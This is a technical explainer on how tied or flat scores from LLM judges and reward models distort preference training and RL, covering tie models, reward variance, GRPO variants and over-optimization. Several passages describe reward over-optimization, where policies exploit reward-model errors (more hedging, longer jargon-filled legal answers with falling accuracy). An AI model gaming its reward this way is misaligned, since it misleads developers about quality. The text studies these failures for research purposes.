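Ties can hide differences that a judge can detect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores and tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores were equal but the dataset's reference scores differed. In direct comparisons of these pairs, GPT-5 chose the answer with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. That win rate implies an average reward gap of about 1.3, whereas breaking these ties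 at random would have taught the reward model a gap of zero. The 78.5% depends on the quality of the reference scores, which came with the dataset and were not new human votes.

Side-by-side comparison does not always remove ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared pairs of passages found by a search engine and still called about 24% to 45% of the pairs ties. They did so more often when the passages were closer in quality, but they seldom chose the worse passage.

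A judge's tie accurately reflects human judgments when people are divided over which answer is better, but it loses information when they agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) separates these two kinds of pairs, and developers can do the same by collecting several human comparisons for a sample of their tied pairs.

### Giving ties their own outcome

The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so statisticians extended it decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot detect a difference smaller than some threshold and declares a tie instead. Davidson (1970) kept the odds of a win against a loss the same as in the Bradley-Terry model and took some probability from both for ties. If *a* and *b* are e raised to the two rewards, the chances that A wins are:

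Rao-Kupper: *a* ÷ (*a* + θ*b*)

Davidson: *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*))

Larger values of θ or ν mean more ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets θ to 3 and ν to 1, which makes two equally good answers tie half the time. The table applies those settings to two answers whose true reward gap is 1, then shows the gap an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn.

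| Model of ties | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap learned, ties dropped | Gap learned, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Breaking ties with a coin flip shrinks the estimated gap between two responses, whether Davidson's model of ties or Rao and Kupper's is right. Dropping ties doesn't distort the gap if Davidson's model is right, but exaggerates it by almost half if Rao and Kupper's is. A reward model that predicts ties as a third outcome avoids both errors, as long as the developer has chosen the right model of ties.

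Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, proved that under Rao and Kupper's model, breaking ties by coin flip can shrink a gap by only a limited amount. With θ at 3, it can shrink by at most 0.51. The gap in the earlier example fell much further, from 2.20 to 0.49, because the judge called a tie 70% of the time even though one answer was clearly better. Under the model with θ at 3, answers that far apart would tie only about 21% of the time.

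Tie models are limited in what they can do about a ceiling effect because they treat a tie as evidence that two answers are close in quality. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two answers' rewards together. If the judge tied them because both reached the top of its scale, the answers may still differ widely in quality, in which case the reward model learns to score them too similarly. Dropping such a pair does less harm than training on it, and comparing the two answers directly is better still.

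For ties between similar answers, limited evidence favors the extended models. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and used the two with the closest quality scores as a tied pair. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the trained model worse, and the same happened with summaries. Versions of DPO with a tie outcome could use the tied pairs without this decline. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a reward model that scores videos. With the ordinary loss, the model often gave tied videos scores that were sizably different, while a loss with a tie outcome kept the differences near zero.

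Liu, Ge and Zhu had to use model judges to label ties, because few human-labeled datasets include them. In the same collection of more than 160,000 pairs, one judge labeled 847 pairs as ties and another labeled 3,553. A model of ties therefore depends on which responses its judge labels as equal.

### Using the strength of a preference

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with three established ways of including preference strength in the loss. In the table, "gap" is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's reward.

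| Method | Loss for one pair | Settings, from strongest to weakest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(gap − *m*) | *m* = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −*m* × log σ(gap) | *m* = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −*p* × log σ(gap) − (1 − *p*) × log σ(−gap) | *p* = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |
| Ordinal | −log P(the rater's grade) | learned from the data |

A margin makes training push the two answers' scores further apart. With *m* at 3, a gap of 3 produces the same loss as a gap of zero would in the ordinary formula. Scaling counts a strong preference as if three raters had given it, without requiring any minimum gap. A soft label sets a target gap, which is 2.94 for a *p* of 0.95 and 0.62 for a *p* of 0.65.

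Meta introduced the margin for Llama 2 in 2023 and removed it for Llama 3 in 2024. Chen and colleagues note that Meta also discarded pairs with similar answers when training Llama 3 with DPO. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found no overall gain from the margin. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%.

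Developers choose such settings largely by intuition. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies the loss by 10, 3 or 1 instead of 3, 2 or 1. Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal method learns cut points along the reward gap, so developers don't have to choose these settings. A gap above the highest cut point predicts "much better", and one between the two middle cut points predicts a tie. With only those two middle cut points, placed symmetrically, the method becomes Rao and Kupper's model.

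The main version of the ordinal method came first in 7 of 12 tests, which covered reward models trained from three language models on two human datasets and evaluated on two benchmarks. This makes it a reasonable default but not a consistent winner. In one comparison, it made 282 errors while the ordinary loss made 433, and its average error was 0.50 reward points instead of 3.83. Some of the difference in average error may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because the method penalizes large cut points.

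The ordinal method's accuracy also stayed close to the original 84.3% when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label by one grade, so a rater who gradually starts to call more differences "much better" might do little harm. However, the grades must come from comparing responses directly. If a developer calculates them by subtracting capped scores, two responses that both score 5 still get a preference strength of zero.

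### When both answers look excellent

Preference training uses only the gap between two answers' rewards, so equal leniency towards both cancels out, but the rater still has to notice which answer is better. When both look excellent, a rater who must choose may guess, and random labels shrink the gap the reward model learns. The rater may also choose by length, tone or layout, which is worse because the reward model then learns the raters' shared taste as if it were quality.

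In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of preference labels on tied answers. In 80% of their training pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the other 20%, the two answers were equally correct, but the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". A policy trained with the resulting reward model at first became better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. It answered one riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar".

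Results on several benchmarks suggest that accuracy falls when both answers look good, though none varies answer quality alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes RewardBench's Chat category as pairing good answers with bad ones, and Chat-Hard as pairing great answers with good ones. GPT-4o scored 96.1% on Chat and 76.1% on Chat-Hard, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 97.2% and 70.2%. But *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes Chat-Hard as a set of adversarial prompts, so part of the drop may come from deliberate traps. Even in 2024, a specialized reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4% on Chat-Hard.

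Accuracy also depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. On pairs its scores had tied, GPT-5's accuracy was 94.1% when the reference scores were far apart and 66.3% when they were close. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style, none of Afsharrad and colleagues' 36 reward models got more than 54% right, and most did worse than chance. On the easy part, they got between 69% and 91% right.

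*Chasing the Tail* (2025) scored strong answers against rubrics. The scores matched a reference judge's preferences on only 40% to 49% of pairs, depending on the rubric. Guessing would match half of the pairs, so the paper may have counted ties between rubric scores as errors.

Reward models can also fail in the opposite way, by scoring equally good answers differently. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a test for this called Ties, with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. The reward model ranked first on the whole benchmark scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 67.2.

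This scoring still allows fairly large differences between correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues applied a stricter rule to four reward models, counting two rewards as equal only if they differed by less than 10% of the spread for that prompt. The models put correct answers above incorrect ones 93% to 99% of the time, but treated equally good answers as equal only 35% to 45% of the time. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles there that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8.

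Their remedy deliberately creates ties by estimating how uncertain each reward is and giving the same reward to answers it can't reliably separate. In 24 comparisons of policies trained with and without this step, 10 showed a clear improvement and none showed a statistically clear loss, although one average fell sharply because a training run failed. The method could give a good answer the same reward as an excellent one if the reward model can't reliably tell them apart. For one of the four models, the share of equal answers treated as equal rose from 41% to 79%, but the share of better answers ranked higher fell from 97% to 83%.

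Other researchers often leave valid ties out of their tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both use RewardBench 2 without the Ties prompts, and the second counts any tie for first place as an error. That rule is fair because each remaining prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. But a judge can do well on these prompts even if it can't tell a good answer from an excellent one or recognize when two answers are equally good.

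## How flat rewards slow reinforcement learning

Ties shrink the gaps between rewards, which usually slows the policy's learning. When all the answers to a prompt earn exactly the same reward, the policy learns nothing from their rewards.

### From rewards to updates

A policy contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely it is to give each possible answer. For any answer, calculus gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make that answer more likely. Policy-gradient training samples a few answers to a prompt, scores them and takes a small step:

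update = average of (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the answer more likely)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is usually the average reward for the prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a policy can give four answers to a prompt, each with a probability of 25%, and all four earn a 5. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the update. Without a baseline, the algorithm would push all four answers up equally, but their probabilities must add up to 100%, so each would stay at 25%. The same happens if all four answers earn a 1.

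The update also includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the rewards for a prompt are equal, this penalty is all that remains of the update. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the update came from rewards and how much from penalties while training language models on puzzles and other multi-step tasks. They sorted the prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied. The reward part grew with the variation, while the penalty part was about the same in every group. Prompts with nearly equal rewards therefore still change the policy, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues argue that this leads models to write reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the problem.

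### Reward variance and training time

How much do small differences in reward slow training? Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, answer this with a quantity they call reward variance. For one prompt, it is:

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

Reward variance weights each answer by how likely the policy is to give it. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. A reward model can therefore score a brilliant answer far above the rest and still have low reward variance if the policy almost never gives that answer.

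Their main theorem sets a minimum on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant ÷ (reward variance, averaged over prompts)^(1/3)

The minimum training time applies to improving true quality as well as to raising the reward used in training. It doubles if the reward variance falls to an eighth of its original value, and grows tenfold if the variance falls to a thousandth. High variance makes faster training possible but does not guarantee it.

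In the earlier example of a judge that tied on 70% of comparisons, breaking the ties by coin flip shrank the reward gap from 2.20 to 0.49. If the policy gives the two answers equally often, the reward variance falls from 1.21 to 0.06, and the minimum training time becomes 2.7 times as long. A developer could undo this by rescaling the rewards if every gap had shrunk by the same factor, but a ceiling effect shrinks the gaps between strong answers most.

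The proof has three steps:

1. Low variance limits the size of the update. Split the answers into those whose reward is within some distance *c* of the average and those further away. The near ones have small advantages, so their contribution is at most proportional to *c*. The far ones may have large advantages, but they are rare, with a total probability of at most the variance divided by *c*². Setting *c* to the cube root of the variance makes both contributions proportional to that cube root, which is where the exponent of 1/3 comes from.
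2. Low variance would do little harm if it rose quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that it cannot, because the variance can grow at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power.
3. The parameters therefore stay close to their starting values for a time that depends on the variance, and a policy that has barely changed cannot have a much higher average reward.

The theorem applies to models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as ordinary language models do, and to rewards that stay within fixed limits. It assumes infinitely small steps and exact updates, whereas real training estimates each update from a few sampled answers. The constant depends on the length of the answers, the strength of the penalty and how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters. If that sensitivity rose sharply during training, it could offset low variance, but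 Razin and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps. Take the four answers from the opening section and two imaginary reward models:

| Reward model | A (3.4) | B (4.1) | C (4.8) | D (5.6) | Pairs in the right order, of 6 | Reward variance |
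|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 5.00 | 5.01 | 5.02 | 5.03 | 6 | 0.000125 |
| Less accurate | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |

The second model wrongly ranks A above B. But if the policy starts out equally likely to give each of the four answers and has one adjustable number for each, a small first training step with the second model raises average true quality about 80 times as much as the same step with the first model.

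Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training take arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one that works quickly because it scores one very good answer far above everything else. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy. For example, each reward model might give a high reward to a different excellent answer, and a policy learns slowly if it almost never gives the rewarded answer.

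Both results assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible answer. In a real language model, all answers share the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the others. The theorems show only that such reward models exist, not that they are common.

To test the idea in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with six reward models. They used the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers by other models. The sixth used ArmoRM's rewards but divided them by a thousand on half of the prompts, which kept the order of the answers but made the rewards on those prompts almost flat. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

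| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, half the prompts nearly flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

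The perfectly accurate but flat reward model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, a less accurate model even did better than ArmoRM itself, though its gains leveled off sooner.

After the first sixth of training, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The comparison included a model built to combine perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, so the negative figure does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

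The correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was weaker, at 0.26 to 0.41, in four variations of the experiment. All four used a smaller policy, and some also used different training data, another stand-in for true quality or another way of scaling rewards. In the same variations, the correlation between variance and the gain in the training reward was 0.66 to 0.94. Variance is therefore a better guide to how fast a policy's training reward will rise than to whether its answers will improve.

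Tests with four public reward models support the same conclusion. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward. It was also the least accurate on the policies' answers and never produced the largest gain in true quality.

The artificial flat model resembles a ceiling effect on half of the prompts, except that a real ceiling gives answers of unequal quality exactly the same score. Razin and colleagues' measure of accuracy counts these ties as errors, so an accuracy test can reveal them, but it can't reveal rewards that are almost equal and in the right order.

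### How GRPO turns scores into advantages

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate the baseline. GRPO avoids that cost by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and comparing them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

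Here are the advantages for the four answers under each rater from the opening section. The first row uses the true qualities, with no rounding and no upper limit on the score.

| Rater's offset | Scores, A to D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3.4, 4.1, 4.8, 5.6 | −1.32 | −0.46 | +0.40 | +1.38 |
| −0.8 | 3, 3, 4, 5 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
| 0 | 3, 4, 5, 5 | −1.51 | −0.30 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
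| +0.8 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| +1.6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The severe rater's scores push the policy most strongly toward D, the best answer. The lenient rater's scores (+0.8) mostly steer the policy away from A. They also reward B as much as D, so the policy becomes more likely to give B, which is worse than the average of the four answers. In the last row, the formula would divide zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard software then sets all the advantages to zero.

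Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference. This weakens the link between reward variance and learning speed that Razin and colleagues proved for the ordinary update. With two answers per prompt, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the gap, unless the rewards tie. Razin and colleagues repeated their test of public reward models with GRPO, using three policies. The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true quality for two policies and the second largest for the third, though some of the margins were within the variation between runs. The clearest problem under GRPO is a group of answers that all get the same reward.

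### How often a whole group ties

For answers that either pass or fail, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all *G* answers in a group earn the same reward:

probability of no differences = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

where *p* is the chance that an answer passes. The first term also gives the probability that every answer reaches the top of a longer scale, with *p* as the saturation rate.

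| Saturation rate | All at the top, groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

These figures assume that every prompt has the same saturation rate. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes ties more common at the same average saturation rate. If half of the prompts always earn the top score and the other half earn it 80% of the time, the average is 90%, but 58% of groups of eight are tied instead of 43%.

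Larger groups help, but they take more compute and eventually become impractical. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a task on which the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Even with 128 answers per group, about 98.7% of groups produce no update. The formula is symmetric in success and failure, so the same percentage applies when only one answer in 10,000 falls short of the top score.

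*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training loss and accuracy can look stable even after the updates have stopped having any effect. With a lenient judge, the average score would also be high, which looks like success. A better check, which *SCOPE-RL* uses, is the share of prompts whose responses receive different rewards. Developers should calculate this share separately for each kind of task, because it can vary greatly between tasks, according to research that *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews.

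### When a tenth of a point becomes a full-size update

GRPO has the opposite problem when rewards are almost equal. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.0. The standard deviation is only 0.043, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.73 for the first answer and +0.58 for each of the others. Scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5 would give the same advantages, so a difference of a tenth of a point has the same effect as a difference of a whole point.

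A finer scale doesn't prevent this. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case of eight answers in which seven tie and one scores a single step higher. The higher answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, whether the step is a full point or a thousandth of one. (The paper uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

Full-size updates are harmless if the small differences are real. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why they often are not. They treat each reward as true quality plus random noise, so that:

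variance of rewards = variance of true quality + variance of noise

Suppose the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for about 1% of the variance in their rewards. If the answers are all about equally good, and their true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80%. GRPO gives both prompts advantages of the same overall size, so the second prompt pushes the policy just as hard as the first, but in a mostly random direction.

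Consistent biases do more harm because they push updates in the same direction on every prompt. If a reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, GRPO turns that small difference into a full-size update whenever the answers are otherwise equal. Viswanathan and colleagues' tests with equally good answers suggest that GRPO has many such differences to amplify.

### Removing the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group average without then dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does. The scores 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.0 then give advantages of −0.075 and +0.025, a tenth of those for 4, 5, 5 and 5.

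Li and colleagues tested removing the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with rewards from a reward model. Without the division, the model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on a general test and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. When the reward also favored varied answers, removing the division improved the general result by a similar amount, but the creative writing result fell slightly, from 69.7% to 68.8%. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons. On math problems with a reliable pass or fail, the division made little difference.

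*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the paper's example, GRPO treats rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 almost identically to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

In the example with 80% noise, removing the division makes the update smaller, so prompts with real differences have more influence. The rewards within each group are still just as noisy, so the update still points in a mostly random direction.

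There is also a case for keeping the division. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division stops prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating and makes training more stable. It also gives more weight to prompts that the policy has nearly mastered. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of a GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, or to its square if the division is removed. A group in which seven of eight answers pass therefore gets about 66% as much weight as a group in which four pass, or 44% without the division. If the single failure is a real mistake, removing the division makes the policy slower to correct it.

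*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* describes the compromise of dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. This keeps rewards on a steady scale, and a group with tiny differences still gets a small update.

### Skipping prompts with flat rewards

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and samples replacements. This avoids updates that contain only the penalty, but generating and scoring the discarded answers still takes compute.

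Wang and colleagues went further, ranking prompts by reward variance and training only on those with the highest variance. They tried this with four training methods on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The table shows each run's best success rate, in percent, before and after adding the filter.

| Method | Box-pushing puzzle | Slippery grid | Math questions | Number game | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
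| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 | +6.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 | +2.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 | +2.4 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 | +0.8 |

The paper reports an average of +3.7 for GRPO, but its four task results average +2.4. The filter helped in most cases, and more than half of the total gain came from the box-pushing puzzle. The filter also helped DAPO, which already skips exact ties, so prompts with nearly equal rewards seem to do some harm too.

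To test the effect of reward variance more directly, Wang and colleagues divided the prompts into quarters by variance and trained a separate model on each. Success fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

High reward variance is useful only when it reflects the quality of the work. On the slippery grid, a character may slide in a direction it did not choose, and the researchers varied how often this happened. The filter clearly helped when up to half of the moves were random. At 80% or more, the benefit disappeared because the differences in reward mostly reflected luck. An erratic judge would presumably cause the same problem.

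When a ceiling effect causes the flat rewards, filtering out the affected prompts gives the policy even less training in turning good answers into excellent ones, as dropping tied pairs from preference data does.

### Stretching the rewards

Instead of removing flat prompts, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, spread their rewards out. For each group, their method finds the new rewards with the largest possible variance, subject to three conditions:

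- every reward stays within the original limits
- the average stays the same, with each answer weighted by how likely the starting policy was to give it
- no answer overtakes one that originally scored higher

They prove that the solution has at most three different values, which are the maximum, the minimum and one in between. In their experiments with Pythia and two public reward models, the method reached higher true quality than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, again with ArmoRM as the proxy. GRPO cancels any uniform stretching of the rewards, so the benefit must have come from their new pattern, which moves middling answers towards the extremes.

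On a five-point scale, the new pattern can be harmful. Suppose the four answers are equally likely and the severe rater scores them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The stretched rewards are 1, 4, 5 and 5. C and D are now tied, although the rater scored D higher. A and B had the same score but now get a 1 and a 4, and which one gets the 1 depends only on how the software sorted them. The third condition permits splitting ties because it protects the order of unequal scores but does not require equal scores to stay equal. Four answers that all scored 4 would become 1, 5, 5 and 5, so the policy would learn to avoid one of them for no reason. This is mainly a danger for judges that score in whole numbers, because reward models that produce many decimals rarely give exact ties.

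When answers tie at the maximum, stretching does nothing. Raising one reward would break the upper limit, and lowering one would reduce the average.

### Why these methods cannot order tied answers

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines a more direct way to get an update from a group in which every answer is correct. It adds imaginary answers with a reward of zero, so that the real ones score above average. Adding one such answer to four real ones that scored 5 gives each real answer an advantage of +0.5. Adding more imaginary failures raises that advantage further, but the paper warns that larger advantages do not mean better performance.

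The table compares the methods on the two groups from the more lenient raters, in which C and D tie at the top.

| Method | Scores 4, 5, 5, 5 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | no update from rewards |
| Skipping ties (DAPO) | the same as GRPO | replaced with another group |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | −0.75, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 | no update from rewards |
| Stretching, then GRPO | the same as GRPO | no update from rewards |
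| One imaginary failure | not needed | +0.5 for all four |

C and D never get different advantages from their scores, because the scores don't distinguish them. A method can separate them only by using other information. The stretching example uses sorting order, which has nothing to do with quality. *EP-GRPO* describes a method called RL-ZVP that uses how uncertain the policy was about each word. This does produce an update, but uncertainty doesn't measure quality either.

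Even a bonus for variety does not always help. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with such a bonus and groups of two, GRPO gives zero advantage to two different good answers, just as it does to two copies of the same good answer. To favor D over C, the developer needs new evidence about the answers themselves, such as a direct comparison or a stricter score.

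## Why errors among the best answers matter most

Flat rewards slow training, but rewards also determine which answers the policy learns to give. A policy trained for long enough mostly gives the answers that its reward model or judge scores highest. Errors in scoring those answers therefore do more damage than errors in scoring poor ones.

### The policy that training aims for

The last step of RLHF balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy with the best balance has a simple formula:

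probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. For two answers to the same prompt, *Z* cancels out:

new ratio = starting ratio × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Suppose a policy starts with a 20% chance of giving a good answer and a 2% chance of giving an excellent one. The table shows the ratio of the good answer's probability to the excellent answer's in the best-balanced policy.

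| β | Both score 5 | Excellent answer scores one point higher | Good answer scores one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.35 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.18 | 546 |

If the two answers get the same score, the ratio stays at 10 to 1 for every β. Both answers can become more common as weaker ones become rarer, but the excellent answer can never make up more than 1 in 11 responses, or about 9%. If the excellent answer scores one point higher and β is 0.5, the ratio falls to about 1.35 to 1. If the excellent answer scores lower, weakening the penalty makes it even rarer.

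*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. If the penalty is too weak, real training could increase the good answer's 10 to 1 head start on a tie.

### When more reward means worse answers

Reward over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case in a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and the reverse happened for only four. Its answers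 had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

This can happen even when a reward model is right about typical answers. The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate *N* answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this method for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few samples, the winner is usually correct. With many, it comes from the extreme top of the scale, where wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly:

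*N* = exp((difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the averages are one point apart, that is about 7 answers when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not fully prevent this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studied reward models that occasionally give extremely high scores. As the policy moved away from the starting model, true quality, as measured by a stronger evaluator, rose and then collapsed. The penalty is an average over all the policy's answers, so a shift towards a few overrated ones increases it only slightly.

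### A theorem about the top of the scale

*Chasing the Tail* uses the formula for the best-balanced policy to work out which of a reward model's mistakes matter most. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let *u* be an answer's rank according to the reward model and *q*(*u*) its true rank. The trained policy's win rate, meaning how often its answer beats one from the starting policy, is then:

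win rate = ∫₀¹ *q*(*u*) × exp(*u* ÷ β) d*u* ÷ (β × (exp(1 ÷ β) − 1))

This is an average of true quality in which an answer's weight grows exponentially with how highly the reward model ranks it. At a β of 0.1, the top-ranked tenth of answers has 63% of the weight, and the bottom tenth has less than 0.01%. The theorem also shows that the trained policy's distance from the starting policy depends only on β, not on which answers the reward model misjudges. This distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical.

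The table applies the formula to four imaginary reward models. "Reversed" means the model ranks the answers in that group in exactly the wrong order but still places the group correctly relative to the others.

| β | KL divergence | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best 10% correct, the rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% | 49% |
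| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% | 97% |

Reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers does almost no harm, but reversing the best half causes over-optimization, where the win rate rises to 63% and then falls back towards 50%. A reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly is worse than useless when the penalty is strong, but nearly matches a perfect one when the penalty is weak.

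*Chasing the Tail* plots similar curves and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among high-scoring answers. It also calculates the worst possible result for a reward model that ranks only a given share of the best answers correctly. At a share of about 40%, that result is already near the optimum.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the best-balanced policy. It also assumes that equally good answers always get equal rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues found that real reward models often score such answers differently, and a policy can exploit those differences too.

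### Why a reversal is worse than a tie

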